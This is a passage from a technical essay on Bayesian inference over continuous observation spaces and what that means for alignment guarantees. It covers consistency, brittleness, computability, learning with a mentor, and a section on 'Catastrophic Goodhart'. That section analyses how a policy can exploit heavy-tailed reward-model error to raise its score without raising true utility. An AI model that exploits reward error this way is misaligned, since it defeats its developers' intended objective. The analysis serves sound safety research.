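The break therefore comes with infinitely many outcomes and an unrestricted class of hypotheses. Passing from counts to voltages adds no further break.

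Schwartz's condition is not necessary. With the noiseless sensor that made the covering numbers infinite, any two hypotheses have infinite divergence, but one observation is enough to identify the true one. The condition can also be hard to meet. Owhadi and colleagues point out that in infinite-dimensional problems, two distributions usually give probability 1 to disjoint sets, so few hypotheses have finite divergence from the truth.

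Freedman also found a prior on the distributions over counts that gives positive probability to every nonempty open set but is consistent only for a meagre set of true distributions. A set is nowhere dense if its closure contains no nonempty open set, and meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. In 1965 he showed that inconsistency is typical in this topological sense. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) reports that such examples persuaded many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unsuitable for problems with infinitely many parameters, and that Schwartz's theorem gained attention slowly. Well-behaved priors also exist for these problems, including the tail-free priors that Freedman introduced.

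### Belot's objection

Gordon Belot raised a related objection in 2013 that applies even when each observation has only two possible values. Belot calls it a kind of arrogance that a Bayesian agent must be certain its beliefs will converge to the truth, even when they do so only on a meagre set of observation sequences.

For example, suppose an agent watches a lamp and asks whether it will eventually stay red forever. With prior probability 1/2, the colours are independent fair coin tosses. Otherwise, the lamp shows N random colours and then stays red, where N = n has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. If the lamp is green at step m, the agent's probability that it will eventually stay red drops to 1/(2ᵐ + 1). If the lamp is then red for the next m + 1 steps, that probability rises back to at least 1/2.

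On a sequence where this happens infinitely often, the lamp never settles on red and the agent's probability never settles on 0. All sequences outside a meagre set behave this way, because any finite history can continue with a green signal and a long enough run of red. But the agent gives these sequences probability zero. Under fair tosses, the chance that m + 1 red signals follow step m is 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, and these chances have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many such runs occur.

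In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) identifies which questions have this problem, assuming that the prior gives positive probability to every finite sequence of bits. If the agent is estimating a continuous function of the infinite sequence, its estimates converge to the truth on every sequence. For functions of Baire class 1, they converge on all but a meagre set. From class 2 upwards, the estimates for some functions converge only on a meagre set.

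When the observations are bits, an agent's total discounted reward is a continuous function of its history, so estimates of it converge on every history. Whether a lamp is ever green is a question of class 1, and whether it stays red forever from some point on is a question of class 2.

Zaffora Blando lists several replies. Huttegger argues that topology and probability are about different things, so a topologically small set need not be improbable. Weatherson recommends imprecise probabilities, of which credal sets are one form. Elga, like Nielsen and Stewart, recommends giving up countable additivity. Huttegger's reply seems strong enough without these changes. The sequences in which the proportion of ones tends to 1/2 also form a meagre set, and expecting such a sequence from a fair coin is hardly arrogant.

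### How a tiny change to the model can reverse a conclusion

The results so far assume that the truth is among the hypotheses or near them in divergence. Owhadi and colleagues study what happens when the model is slightly wrong, by letting each hypothesis move a small distance in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric and, in some cases, in total variation. They also assume that the agent learns each observation only to within a precision δ, so that every observation has positive probability.

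Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent confident that a lamp is sound. A sound lamp's brightness is uniform on [0,1], and a faulty lamp's brightness has density 2x. Both densities equal 1 at x = 0.5, so a reading of 0.5 leaves the agent's confidence unchanged.

Suppose we now take all the probability that the distribution for a sound lamp gives to an interval of width 0.00001 around 0.5 and spread it evenly over the rest of [0,1]. This changes the distribution by 0.00001 in total variation distance. If the agent then learns that the reading is within a millionth of 0.5, it becomes certain that the lamp is faulty, because a sound lamp could not have produced that reading. If we make the gap in the distribution for a faulty lamp instead, the agent becomes certain that the lamp is sound.

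This requires a precise reading. If the agent learns only that the reading lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the gap lowers the probability of that observation by about one part in 2,000, and the probability of a fault rises from 0.001 to 0.0010005.

The general theorem uses the same mechanism. Assume that the greatest probability any hypothesis gives to any ball of radius δ tends to zero as δ shrinks. Then for every permitted distance α > 0, some δ is small enough that every such ball has probability less than α under every hypothesis. We can therefore remove all probability from the ball around one observation under almost every hypothesis without exceeding the permitted distance. If we spare only the hypotheses for which the quantity of interest is nearly as large as the prior allows, its posterior expectation is close to its greatest possible value. Sparing different hypotheses brings it close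 to its least possible value. More data do not prevent this, because the likelihood is a product and a single zero factor makes it zero.

Agreement on many summary statistics does not help either. Suppose all the priors under consideration give the same joint distribution to the first k moments of an unknown distribution on [0,1], and that this joint distribution has a density. The first moment is the mean, so its prior distribution is the same under all of them. Yet as δ tends to zero, the lowest and highest posterior expectations of the mean among these priors tend to 0 and 1, however large k is and however many observations the agent has.

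When there are only a few possible outcomes, a small change in their probabilities has a limited effect. If green and red each have probability 1/2, moving 0.001 of probability from one to the other changes the likelihood of 1,000 observations by a factor of at most about 7.4. But if a sensor has a million equally likely readings, moving a millionth of the probability can rule one of them out. The companion paper *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) therefore says that discretized versions of continuous systems could be brittle too. The effect depends on how large the model's error is compared with the probability of what the agent observes.

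### Replies to brittleness

One objection is that someone has to know the reading to put the gap in the right place. If we fix the gap at 0.5 in advance, a lamp that follows either original distribution produces a reading there with probability 0.00001. Owhadi and colleagues answer that sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. That is a fair defence of the theorem as a statement about worst cases, but it does not show that an agent with a slightly wrong model is likely to be badly misled.

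One could instead forbid hypotheses that make the data too improbable, but Owhadi and colleagues show that this limits learning. Suppose an agent wants to know the probability that a reading is at least 3/4, and its priors say only that the expected mean reading is 3/8. Before any data, the highest possible answer is 1/2. Now require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor c of some reference value. When c = 1, the data are equally likely under all hypotheses, so the answer stays at 1/2 and the agent learns nothing. For very precise data the highest answer is

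1/(1 + 1/c²),

which is 0.8 for c = 2 and 0.99 for c = 10. If the tolerance applies to each reading separately, it accumulates. A tolerance of 1 per cent per reading allows an answer of 0.88 after 100 readings.

Requiring a small Kullback–Leibler divergence rules out a gap with probability exactly zero, but it allows one with a tiny positive probability. If we multiply the density inside the gap in the lamp example by 10⁻⁹, instead of setting it to zero, the divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.0002. A reading inside the gap still makes the agent almost certain of a fault.

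In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) have the agent condition on the event that the model produces data whose empirical distribution is close to the observed one, rather than exactly the observed data. When they measure closeness by relative entropy, they approximate the resulting "coarsened" posterior by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1.

Coarsening treats the lamp's reading much as the imprecise measurement did, so a narrow gap has little effect. The approximation gives less protection because it leaves a factor of zero at zero, although raising a factor of 10⁻⁹ to the power 0.1 increases it to about 0.13. The agent also learns less, since it can no longer fully separate hypotheses that predict nearly the same data.

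Measurement noise has a similar effect if the agent knows its distribution. If the sensor adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the gap lowers the density of a reading at 0.5 by only about 0.004 per cent. But if the agent's noise distribution may also be slightly wrong, one can put the gap in the distribution of the noisy readings.

Whether credal sets help depends on how the agent updates them. Owhadi and colleagues already consider a whole set of priors, and an agent gets their bounds if it updates each prior separately and then takes the worst case. Suppose the agent can use the lamp, with payoff 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or replace it, with payoff 1/2. Before the agent measures the brightness, using the lamp has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.999. After any sufficiently precise reading, some permitted prior makes a fault certain, so the worst-case expected payoff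 of using the lamp drops to 0 and the agent replaces it. The agent would therefore do better not to measure the brightness. Statisticians call this widening of the bounds dilation.

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome because its update accounts for what it would have received after other readings. If it plans to use the lamp after every other reading, then using it after this one too guarantees 0.999 overall, because moving probability between readings does not change the probability that the lamp is sound. Replacing the lamp after this reading alone would lower the guarantee slightly. But if the agent planned to replace the lamp after every other reading, replacing it here too would give the better worst case, so the protection comes from choosing a good plan for all readings together.

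If payoffs lie in [0,1] and each hypothesis moves by at most α in total variation, the expected payoff of a fixed plan changes by at most α after one observation and by at most nα after n independent observations. Brittleness affects beliefs after an improbable observation much more than it affects the value of a plan made in advance.

### A computable model with uncomputable beliefs

Even an agent with the right model may be unable to compute its posterior. A distribution is computable if some program can use coin tosses to sample from it to any accuracy. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) gives a computable joint distribution of two quantities for which no program can compute the conditional distribution of one given the other.

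An agent may be unable to compute its beliefs because they can depend discontinuously on what it observes. A program reads only finitely many digits of a real number before it produces each part of its output, so any function it computes is continuous. Suppose a fair coin decides whether X is a random rational in (0,1), with every such rational possible, or a uniformly distributed number in (0,1). After learning X exactly, the agent should be certain which case holds. But no finite number of digits shows whether X is rational, so no program can give the right answer with probability 1.

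Knowing the joint distribution only approximately causes a related problem. For any x, we can make the conditional distribution at x almost anything by changing the joint distribution by an arbitrarily small Lévy–Prokhorov distance. To do this, we remove any probability already at x and put a small amount there, combined with the desired values of the other quantity. Even a very good approximation of the joint distribution therefore does not constrain the belief after observing x.

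Neither of these explanations applies to the main example, which is a single, fully specified distribution whose conditional probabilities are continuous on a set of probability one. It uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program solves it for all programs. We number all programs 0, 1, 2, …, and generate N and X as follows.

1. Choose a program number N, where N = n has probability (4/5)·5⁻ⁿ.
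2. Write the binary digits of X one at a time by tossing a fair coin, and run program N alongside.
3. If program N halts at step k, let digit k be 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Then go back to the fair coin for all later digits.

This procedure can always produce the next digit by running program N for one more step. It doesn't have to determine whether the program will halt later, so the joint distribution is computable.

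Now suppose the agent learns X = x exactly and wants the probability of each N. If program n never halts, X has density 1 given N = n. If it halts at step k, the density at x is 4/3 when digit k of x is 0 and 2/3 when it is 1. Let aₙ be three times this density, so that aₙ is 3 if program n never halts and 4 or 2 if it does. By Bayes' rule,

P(N = 0 | X = x) = a₀/τ, where τ = a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + ….

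The numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, … are the base-5 digits of τ. If τ begins 3.234, programs 1 and 3 halt and programs 0 and 2 never do. Since only the digits 2, 3 and 4 occur, a good enough approximation of τ determines as many digits as we like. A program that could compute the conditional probability could therefore solve the halting problem.

This argument concerns a single x. Ackerman and colleagues extend it to programs that work only for some x. They compare the sizes of sets of x and show that no program can succeed on a set whose probability is greater than 5/6. They also smooth the construction so that the conditional probabilities are infinitely differentiable functions of x but still uncomputable.

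### Why noise restores computability

If the observation is a count and every possible count has positive probability, the agent can always compute its posterior. For example, it can sample repeatedly from the joint distribution and keep only the samples whose count matches the observed one. If the observation were an exact real number, this method would almost never keep a sample.

Suppose instead that the agent observes U + E, where the noise E is independent of everything else and has a bounded, computable density p. If μ is the distribution of U, then after observing x the agent's probability that U lies in A is

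∫_A p(x − u) dμ(u) / ∫ p(x − u) dμ(u).

A program can approximate both integrals if it can sample from μ and A is a simple enough set, such as an interval with computable endpoints of probability zero. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the conditional distribution is then computable, even if it is not computable given U itself. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) gives the simplest case, in which the noise is uniform on [−ε, ε]. Observing x is then the same as learning that U is within ε of x, so the agent can draw samples until it gets one with U in that range. For ε = 0.001 and U uniform on [0,1], about one sample in 500 qualifies if x is not too close to 0 or 1.

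In the halting example, noise of about 0.001 blurs the binary digits of X after roughly the tenth. A program that halts at step 1,000 changes the distribution of a digit the agent can't see, so the agent can treat the program as one that never halts, with very little error.

In this example, the posteriors computed from noisy readings converge to the posterior for an exact reading as the noise shrinks. But no program can compute how small the noise must be for a given accuracy, because it could then be used to compute the exact posterior, which is uncomputable. Similarly, an agent that receives the binary digits of X one at a time can compute its beliefs after every digit, and they converge with probability one, but it cannot in general compute how close they are to their limit.

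## Do continuous observations change any conclusion about alignment?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and part of it tries to prove guarantees about learning agents. We can say that continuous observations matter for such a guarantee if it holds for every finite observation space but fails for some Polish one, with all other assumptions the same.

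A guarantee can hold for every finite space and still get worse as the space grows. So when a conclusion changes, we should also compare a sensor that has very many possible readings with a continuous one. This comparison isn't made directly in any of the papers and interviews cited below, so we base the verdicts on comparing their results.

### The case that nothing changes

Every real sensor has finitely many possible readings, so a conclusion that holds for every finite observation space holds for every real sensor. The remaining question is how much an agent loses when its sensor rounds a continuous quantity.

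Suppose the agent has finitely many actions and sees only which cell of the observation space contains x. Each cell has diameter at most d, and the reward r(x, a) has Lipschitz constant L in x. The agent picks a point z in each cell and takes the action a that is best at z. If a* is the best action at the true x, then

r(x, a) ≥ r(z, a) − Ld ≥ r(z, a*) − Ld ≥ r(x, a*) − 2Ld.

So the agent loses at most 2Ld compared with seeing x exactly. An 8-bit brightness sensor divides [0,1] into 256 cells of width d = 1/256, so for L = 1 the loss is less than 0.008.

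Finitely many small cells cannot cover all voltages. A sensor could use 5,120 cells of width 1/256 between −10 and 10 volts and report everything else as "out of range". If rewards lie in [0,1], grouping those other voltages together increases the loss by at most the probability that the voltage is out of range. As we saw earlier, this probability is at most 1 per cent if the expected square of the voltage is at most 1, but it can be close to 1 if the mean voltage is unrestricted.

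For problems with many steps, Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015) prove a similar result in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*. They first assume that the state and action spaces are compact, the cost of each step is continuous, and the distribution of the next state varies continuously, in the weak topology, with the state and action.

1. Choose finitely many grid points so that every state is within 1/n of one of them.
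2. Assign each state to its nearest grid point, and average the costs and transition probabilities over all states with the same grid point. This gives a finite model.
3. Find the best policy for the finite model, and use it in the original problem by treating every state as its grid point.

As n grows, the discounted cost of this policy converges to the optimal cost, uniformly over all initial states.

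To get a rate of convergence, Saldi and colleagues also assume that costs are Lipschitz and that the next-state distribution does not change too quickly as the state changes. With N grid points in k dimensions, the excess cost is then at most a constant times N^(−1/k), and they give an example in which no better order is possible. For ten pixels, halving the error bound takes 1,024 times as many grid points. The constant also includes a factor of more than 1/(1 − β)³, where β is the discount factor, which is 1,000 for β = 0.9. An agent that gives the distant future more weight may therefore need a much finer grid.

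When the states are unbounded, the method keeps a large compact set and merges all other states into one. This requires every state to have a compact neighbourhood, which holds for voltages and counts but not for the continuous curves discussed earlier. The costs may be unbounded, but discounting must outpace their expected growth. The convergence is then uniform only over compact sets of initial states.

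These results also require costs or rewards to vary continuously with the state. Suppose instead that the brightness is uniformly distributed on [0,1] and the agent earns 1 for guessing its ninth binary digit. An agent that sees the exact brightness always earns 1. With an 8-bit sensor it earns 1/2 on average, because the ninth digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the sensor reads. A ninth bit would fix this, but the same problem would arise with a reward for guessing the tenth digit. Making the reward continuous doesn't help either. If it rises from 0 to 1 within one cell, its slope must reach at least 256, so the bound 2Ld is at least 2, which is more than the agent could lose.

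The argument from finite sensors is therefore correct, but a guarantee that holds for every finite space may still be useless for a sensor with a trillion readings. Studying the continuous case helps us identify which guarantees have this weakness.

### Models that are all wrong

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent with a bad model of some bits may also fail to learn about other bits that it could have predicted.

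For example, suppose even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.6 and odd-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.9, all independently. The agent considers hypothesis A, which gives these probabilities as 0.6 and 0.5, and hypothesis B, which gives them as 0.5 and 0.6. After 100 pairs of bits, the data typically favour B by a factor of about 190,000, because B's advantage on the odd bits outweighs A's on the even bits. The agent is then almost certain, wrongly, that the even bits are fair coin tosses.

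This failure can occur with binary observations, so it does not count as a change under our test. Continuous observations can add other problems for Bayesian agents, including brittleness and uncomputable beliefs.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hypothesize that the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6 and leave the odd bits completely open. If the true distribution lies in the resulting credal set, every policy's expected reward is at least its worst case over the set. This holds on any measurable space, because an infimum is a lower bound.

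However, the infra-Bayesian theory for Polish spaces excludes total ignorance about a count with no upper limit. So if the observations are such counts, the agent cannot use a hypothesis that leaves the odd-numbered observations completely open, although it could if the counts had an upper limit. By our test this is a change, and it happens because the counts are unbounded.

This change arises in one formalism, though, and an agent can often avoid it, for example by recording every count above a trillion as a trillion if larger counts hardly affect its reward. The theory that uses sets with analytic graphs allows the hypothesis unchanged.

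A model can also be only slightly wrong. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) considers an agent that finds the best policy for an incorrect model and uses it in the true environment. Under mild assumptions, the agent's cost approaches the optimal cost as the models converge to the true one in total variation. If the models converge only weakly, this result requires further restrictions on the environment.

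The two kinds of convergence are the same on a finite space but differ on [0,1]. Suppose a machine always moves to position 0, while the agent's n-th model predicts position 1/n. The agent then chooses between a safe action and a dangerous one, and the safe action is better at every position. A policy that takes the safe action at 1/n and the dangerous action everywhere else is optimal under the n-th model, because that model gives every other position probability zero. The models converge weakly to the truth, but each of these policies takes the dangerous action because the machine is actually at 0.

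Continuous observations change the conclusion that a policy optimal for a nearly correct model is nearly optimal in reality. On a continuous space, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in the weak topology without overlapping, and a discontinuous policy can turn this small difference into a large loss. This does not depend on unboundedness. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (2020) also notes that in a deterministic system, any error puts the model at the maximum total variation distance from the truth.

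In this example, we can solve the problem by requiring the policy to be optimal at every position, including those the model rules out. Noise also helps. If the true and predicted positions both have normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the mean changes the probability of any event by at most 0.004. If rewards lie in [0,1], a policy's expected reward for this one decision also changes by at most 0.004.

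Finite precision is a less reliable remedy. Once n exceeds 256, an 8-bit sensor gives the same reading at 0 and 1/n. But it gives different readings at 1/2 and 1/2 − 1/n for every n, because a cell boundary lies between them. Kara and Yüksel also warn against applying finite-approximation results to models that are wrong in arbitrary ways. Those results concern finite models built from the true environment by a particular method.

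### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Many regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks should tend to zero.

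Without a mentor, the agent cannot succeed even if there are only two actions and nothing to observe. Either action might be disastrous, and the only way to find out is to try it. Continuous observations therefore don't change this conclusion.

With a mentor and finitely many inputs, the agent can simply ask the first time it sees each input and copy the answer afterwards. Its regret is zero, and it never asks more questions than there are inputs.

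Plaut and colleagues prove that this does not extend to all input spaces. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if advice carries over to similar inputs. Specifically, they assume that if the agent sees x and takes the mentor's action for x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L|x − x′|.

To see how this can happen, let the inputs be uniformly distributed on [0,1] and let L = 1.

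1. Divide [0,1] into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a fair coin toss decides which of two actions the mentor takes.
2. The mentor's action is always safe. The other action causes a catastrophe with probability equal to the distance from x to the nearer end of its section, which is 1/40,000 on average. This satisfies the assumption about similar inputs.
3. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. In at least 9,000 sections it can only guess, and about half its guesses are wrong.
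4. The probabilities of catastrophe then add up to about 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000,000/40,000, or 11. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻¹¹, which is less than one in 50,000.

A single wrong guess, like rounding in the one-step problem, does almost no harm, but the harm adds up over a million rounds. This happens because the agent can meet infinitely many different inputs. The payoffs are bounded and vary continuously with the input, so the cause is not unbounded or discontinuous payoffs.

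The conclusion changes by our test, but a precise finite sensor is not much better than a continuous one. If the inputs are uniform over the 1,048,576 readings of a 20-bit sensor, an agent that asks about every new reading asks roughly 640,000 questions in a million rounds.

Limiting the policies that the mentor might be following helps more. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both goals if the agent knows a suitable class of possible mentor policies. A class is suitable if it has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force even the best learner to make when predicting the mentor's actions. If the inputs are smooth, in the sense used for smoothed adversaries in the discussion of regret, finite VC dimension is enough. With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce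 every possible pattern of actions.

For example, suppose the mentor takes one action when x is at least some threshold θ and the other when x is below θ. On [0,1], the class of all such policies has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can show the input 1/2 and declare the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is. This leaves half the interval for θ, so the adversary can show the midpoint of that half and repeat this forever.

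With a b-bit sensor, the adversary can force only b mistakes in this way. Replacing an 8-bit sensor with a 24-bit one raises the Littlestone dimension from 8 to 24, so the difference between finite and continuous inputs hardly matters in practice. But if the mentor may follow any policy, the same replacement raises the dimension from 256 to almost 17 million.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work to environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent must also earn rewards. Under standard online-learning assumptions and the same kind of generalisation between similar inputs as before, the agent's average regret can tend to zero while it asks for help less and less often, even with infinitely many states.

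### Environments that predict the policy

In an earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy described environments that predict the agent as a special case of the problem where all of the agent's models are wrong. If the environment can predict the agent, then the agent cannot predict the environment without a paradox, because the agent could use its prediction to do the opposite of what the environment predicted. None of the agent's hypotheses can therefore describe the environment exactly. This argument applies to any kind of observation, including continuous ones.

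Kosoy's examples need hardly any observations. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing. The result is the same whether the agent's sensor has two possible readings or a continuum of them.

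Continuous observations affect whether a best policy exists. For a single decision with finitely many readings and actions, any payoff that varies continuously with the action probabilities has a best policy. If the readings fill [0,1], a best policy may not exist, as in the earlier example of a predictor that compares two runs of the policy. The payoff in that example is bounded and continuous in the strong topology, so the lack of a best policy is due to the continuum of readings.

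The agent loses very little payoff from this change. By the definition of a supremum, for any ε > 0 there is a policy whose payoff is within ε of the supremum over all policies.

A discontinuous payoff can leave the agent without a best policy even if there is nothing to observe. Suppose a predictor pays the agent 1 − 1/n if the agent will first press a button in round n, and nothing if the agent will never press it. The agent does better the longer it plans to wait, as long as it eventually presses the button. This already happens with a finite observation space, so it does not count as a change by our test.

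### Goodhart effects and heavy tails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, which developers train on human judgements. The score U is the true utility V plus an error X. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, so optimising U strongly may no longer increase V. Developers therefore often penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the original one.

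*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty may not work if the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. Under the paper's assumptions about language models, policies can achieve this too.

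For example, suppose the original policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, so its mean is 2. We change the policy so that the score exceeds some large t with probability 10/t, and keep the relative probabilities the same among outcomes above t and among those at or below it.

| t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | Divergence | New mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
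| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.596 | 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 22.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 22.0 |

The divergence tends to zero while the mean score stays about 20 points above the original. If the true utility lies in [0,1], its expected value changes by at most 0.001 in the second row, so almost all the increase in the score comes from error.

If the original score were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0105 could raise the mean by at most 0.15. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed score, the gain tends to zero as the divergence does. If the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as the penalty is weakened. They point out that independence probably fails in practice.

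With finitely many outputs, scores are bounded. If they span a range of length R, then by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of κ can raise the mean score by at most R√(κ/2), so a small enough divergence keeps the mean near its original value. This can fail with infinitely many outputs, because scores can then be unbounded and heavy-tailed. It can fail even if scores take only whole-number values, but it still holds for continuous scores between 0 and 1.

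But a large finite range is again almost as bad as an unbounded one. If we cap the scores in the example at a million, the policy in the second row still has a mean of 21.9. Kwa and colleagues agree. They note that a language model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, and they count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. They add that a bounded reward prevents the failure.

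The theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still allow high utility. They think the failure is likely if developers instead hold the divergence at a fixed level. Replacing the penalty with a rule that accepts only very high-scoring outputs does not avoid the problem, because heavy-tailed error again leaves expected utility no higher than before.

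They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing useful to a cheating policy. Using the best text 1 per cent of the time would have raised the mean score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. These results from two small models are weak evidence about the rewards that developers use for current systems.

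### How much researchers think the generality matters

Plaut and colleagues make the strongest claim for continuous observations. They call it crucial that their algorithm handles a continuous, unbounded input space, because in many real situations "one never sees the exact same input twice". Their reason also applies to a sensor with a large but finite number of possible readings, such as a camera.

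The developers of infra-Bayesianism also give a computational reason for using Polish spaces. In a space that isn't separable, some points have no good approximation that a computer could store as finite data.

Kosoy's stated reasons for developing the theory are different. In the earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy said that provable alignment would require guarantees for agents whose hypotheses are all false. Kosoy also wanted the theory to handle agents that are part of the world they model, agents that improve themselves, and environments that predict the agent. All of these problems can arise with finitely many observations.

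Filan also asked what an agent would lose by averaging over a credal set instead of taking the worst case. Kosoy answered that it is unclear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space, but called this "more of a technicality". Kosoy's main objection was that any average makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian one, whose guarantees depend on the environment matching something in its prior.

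The technicality arises even without continuous observations. The probability distributions over three colours form a triangle, and we can average over a disc inside it by area. But the space of distributions over infinite sequences of bits has infinitely many dimensions and no natural counterpart to area.
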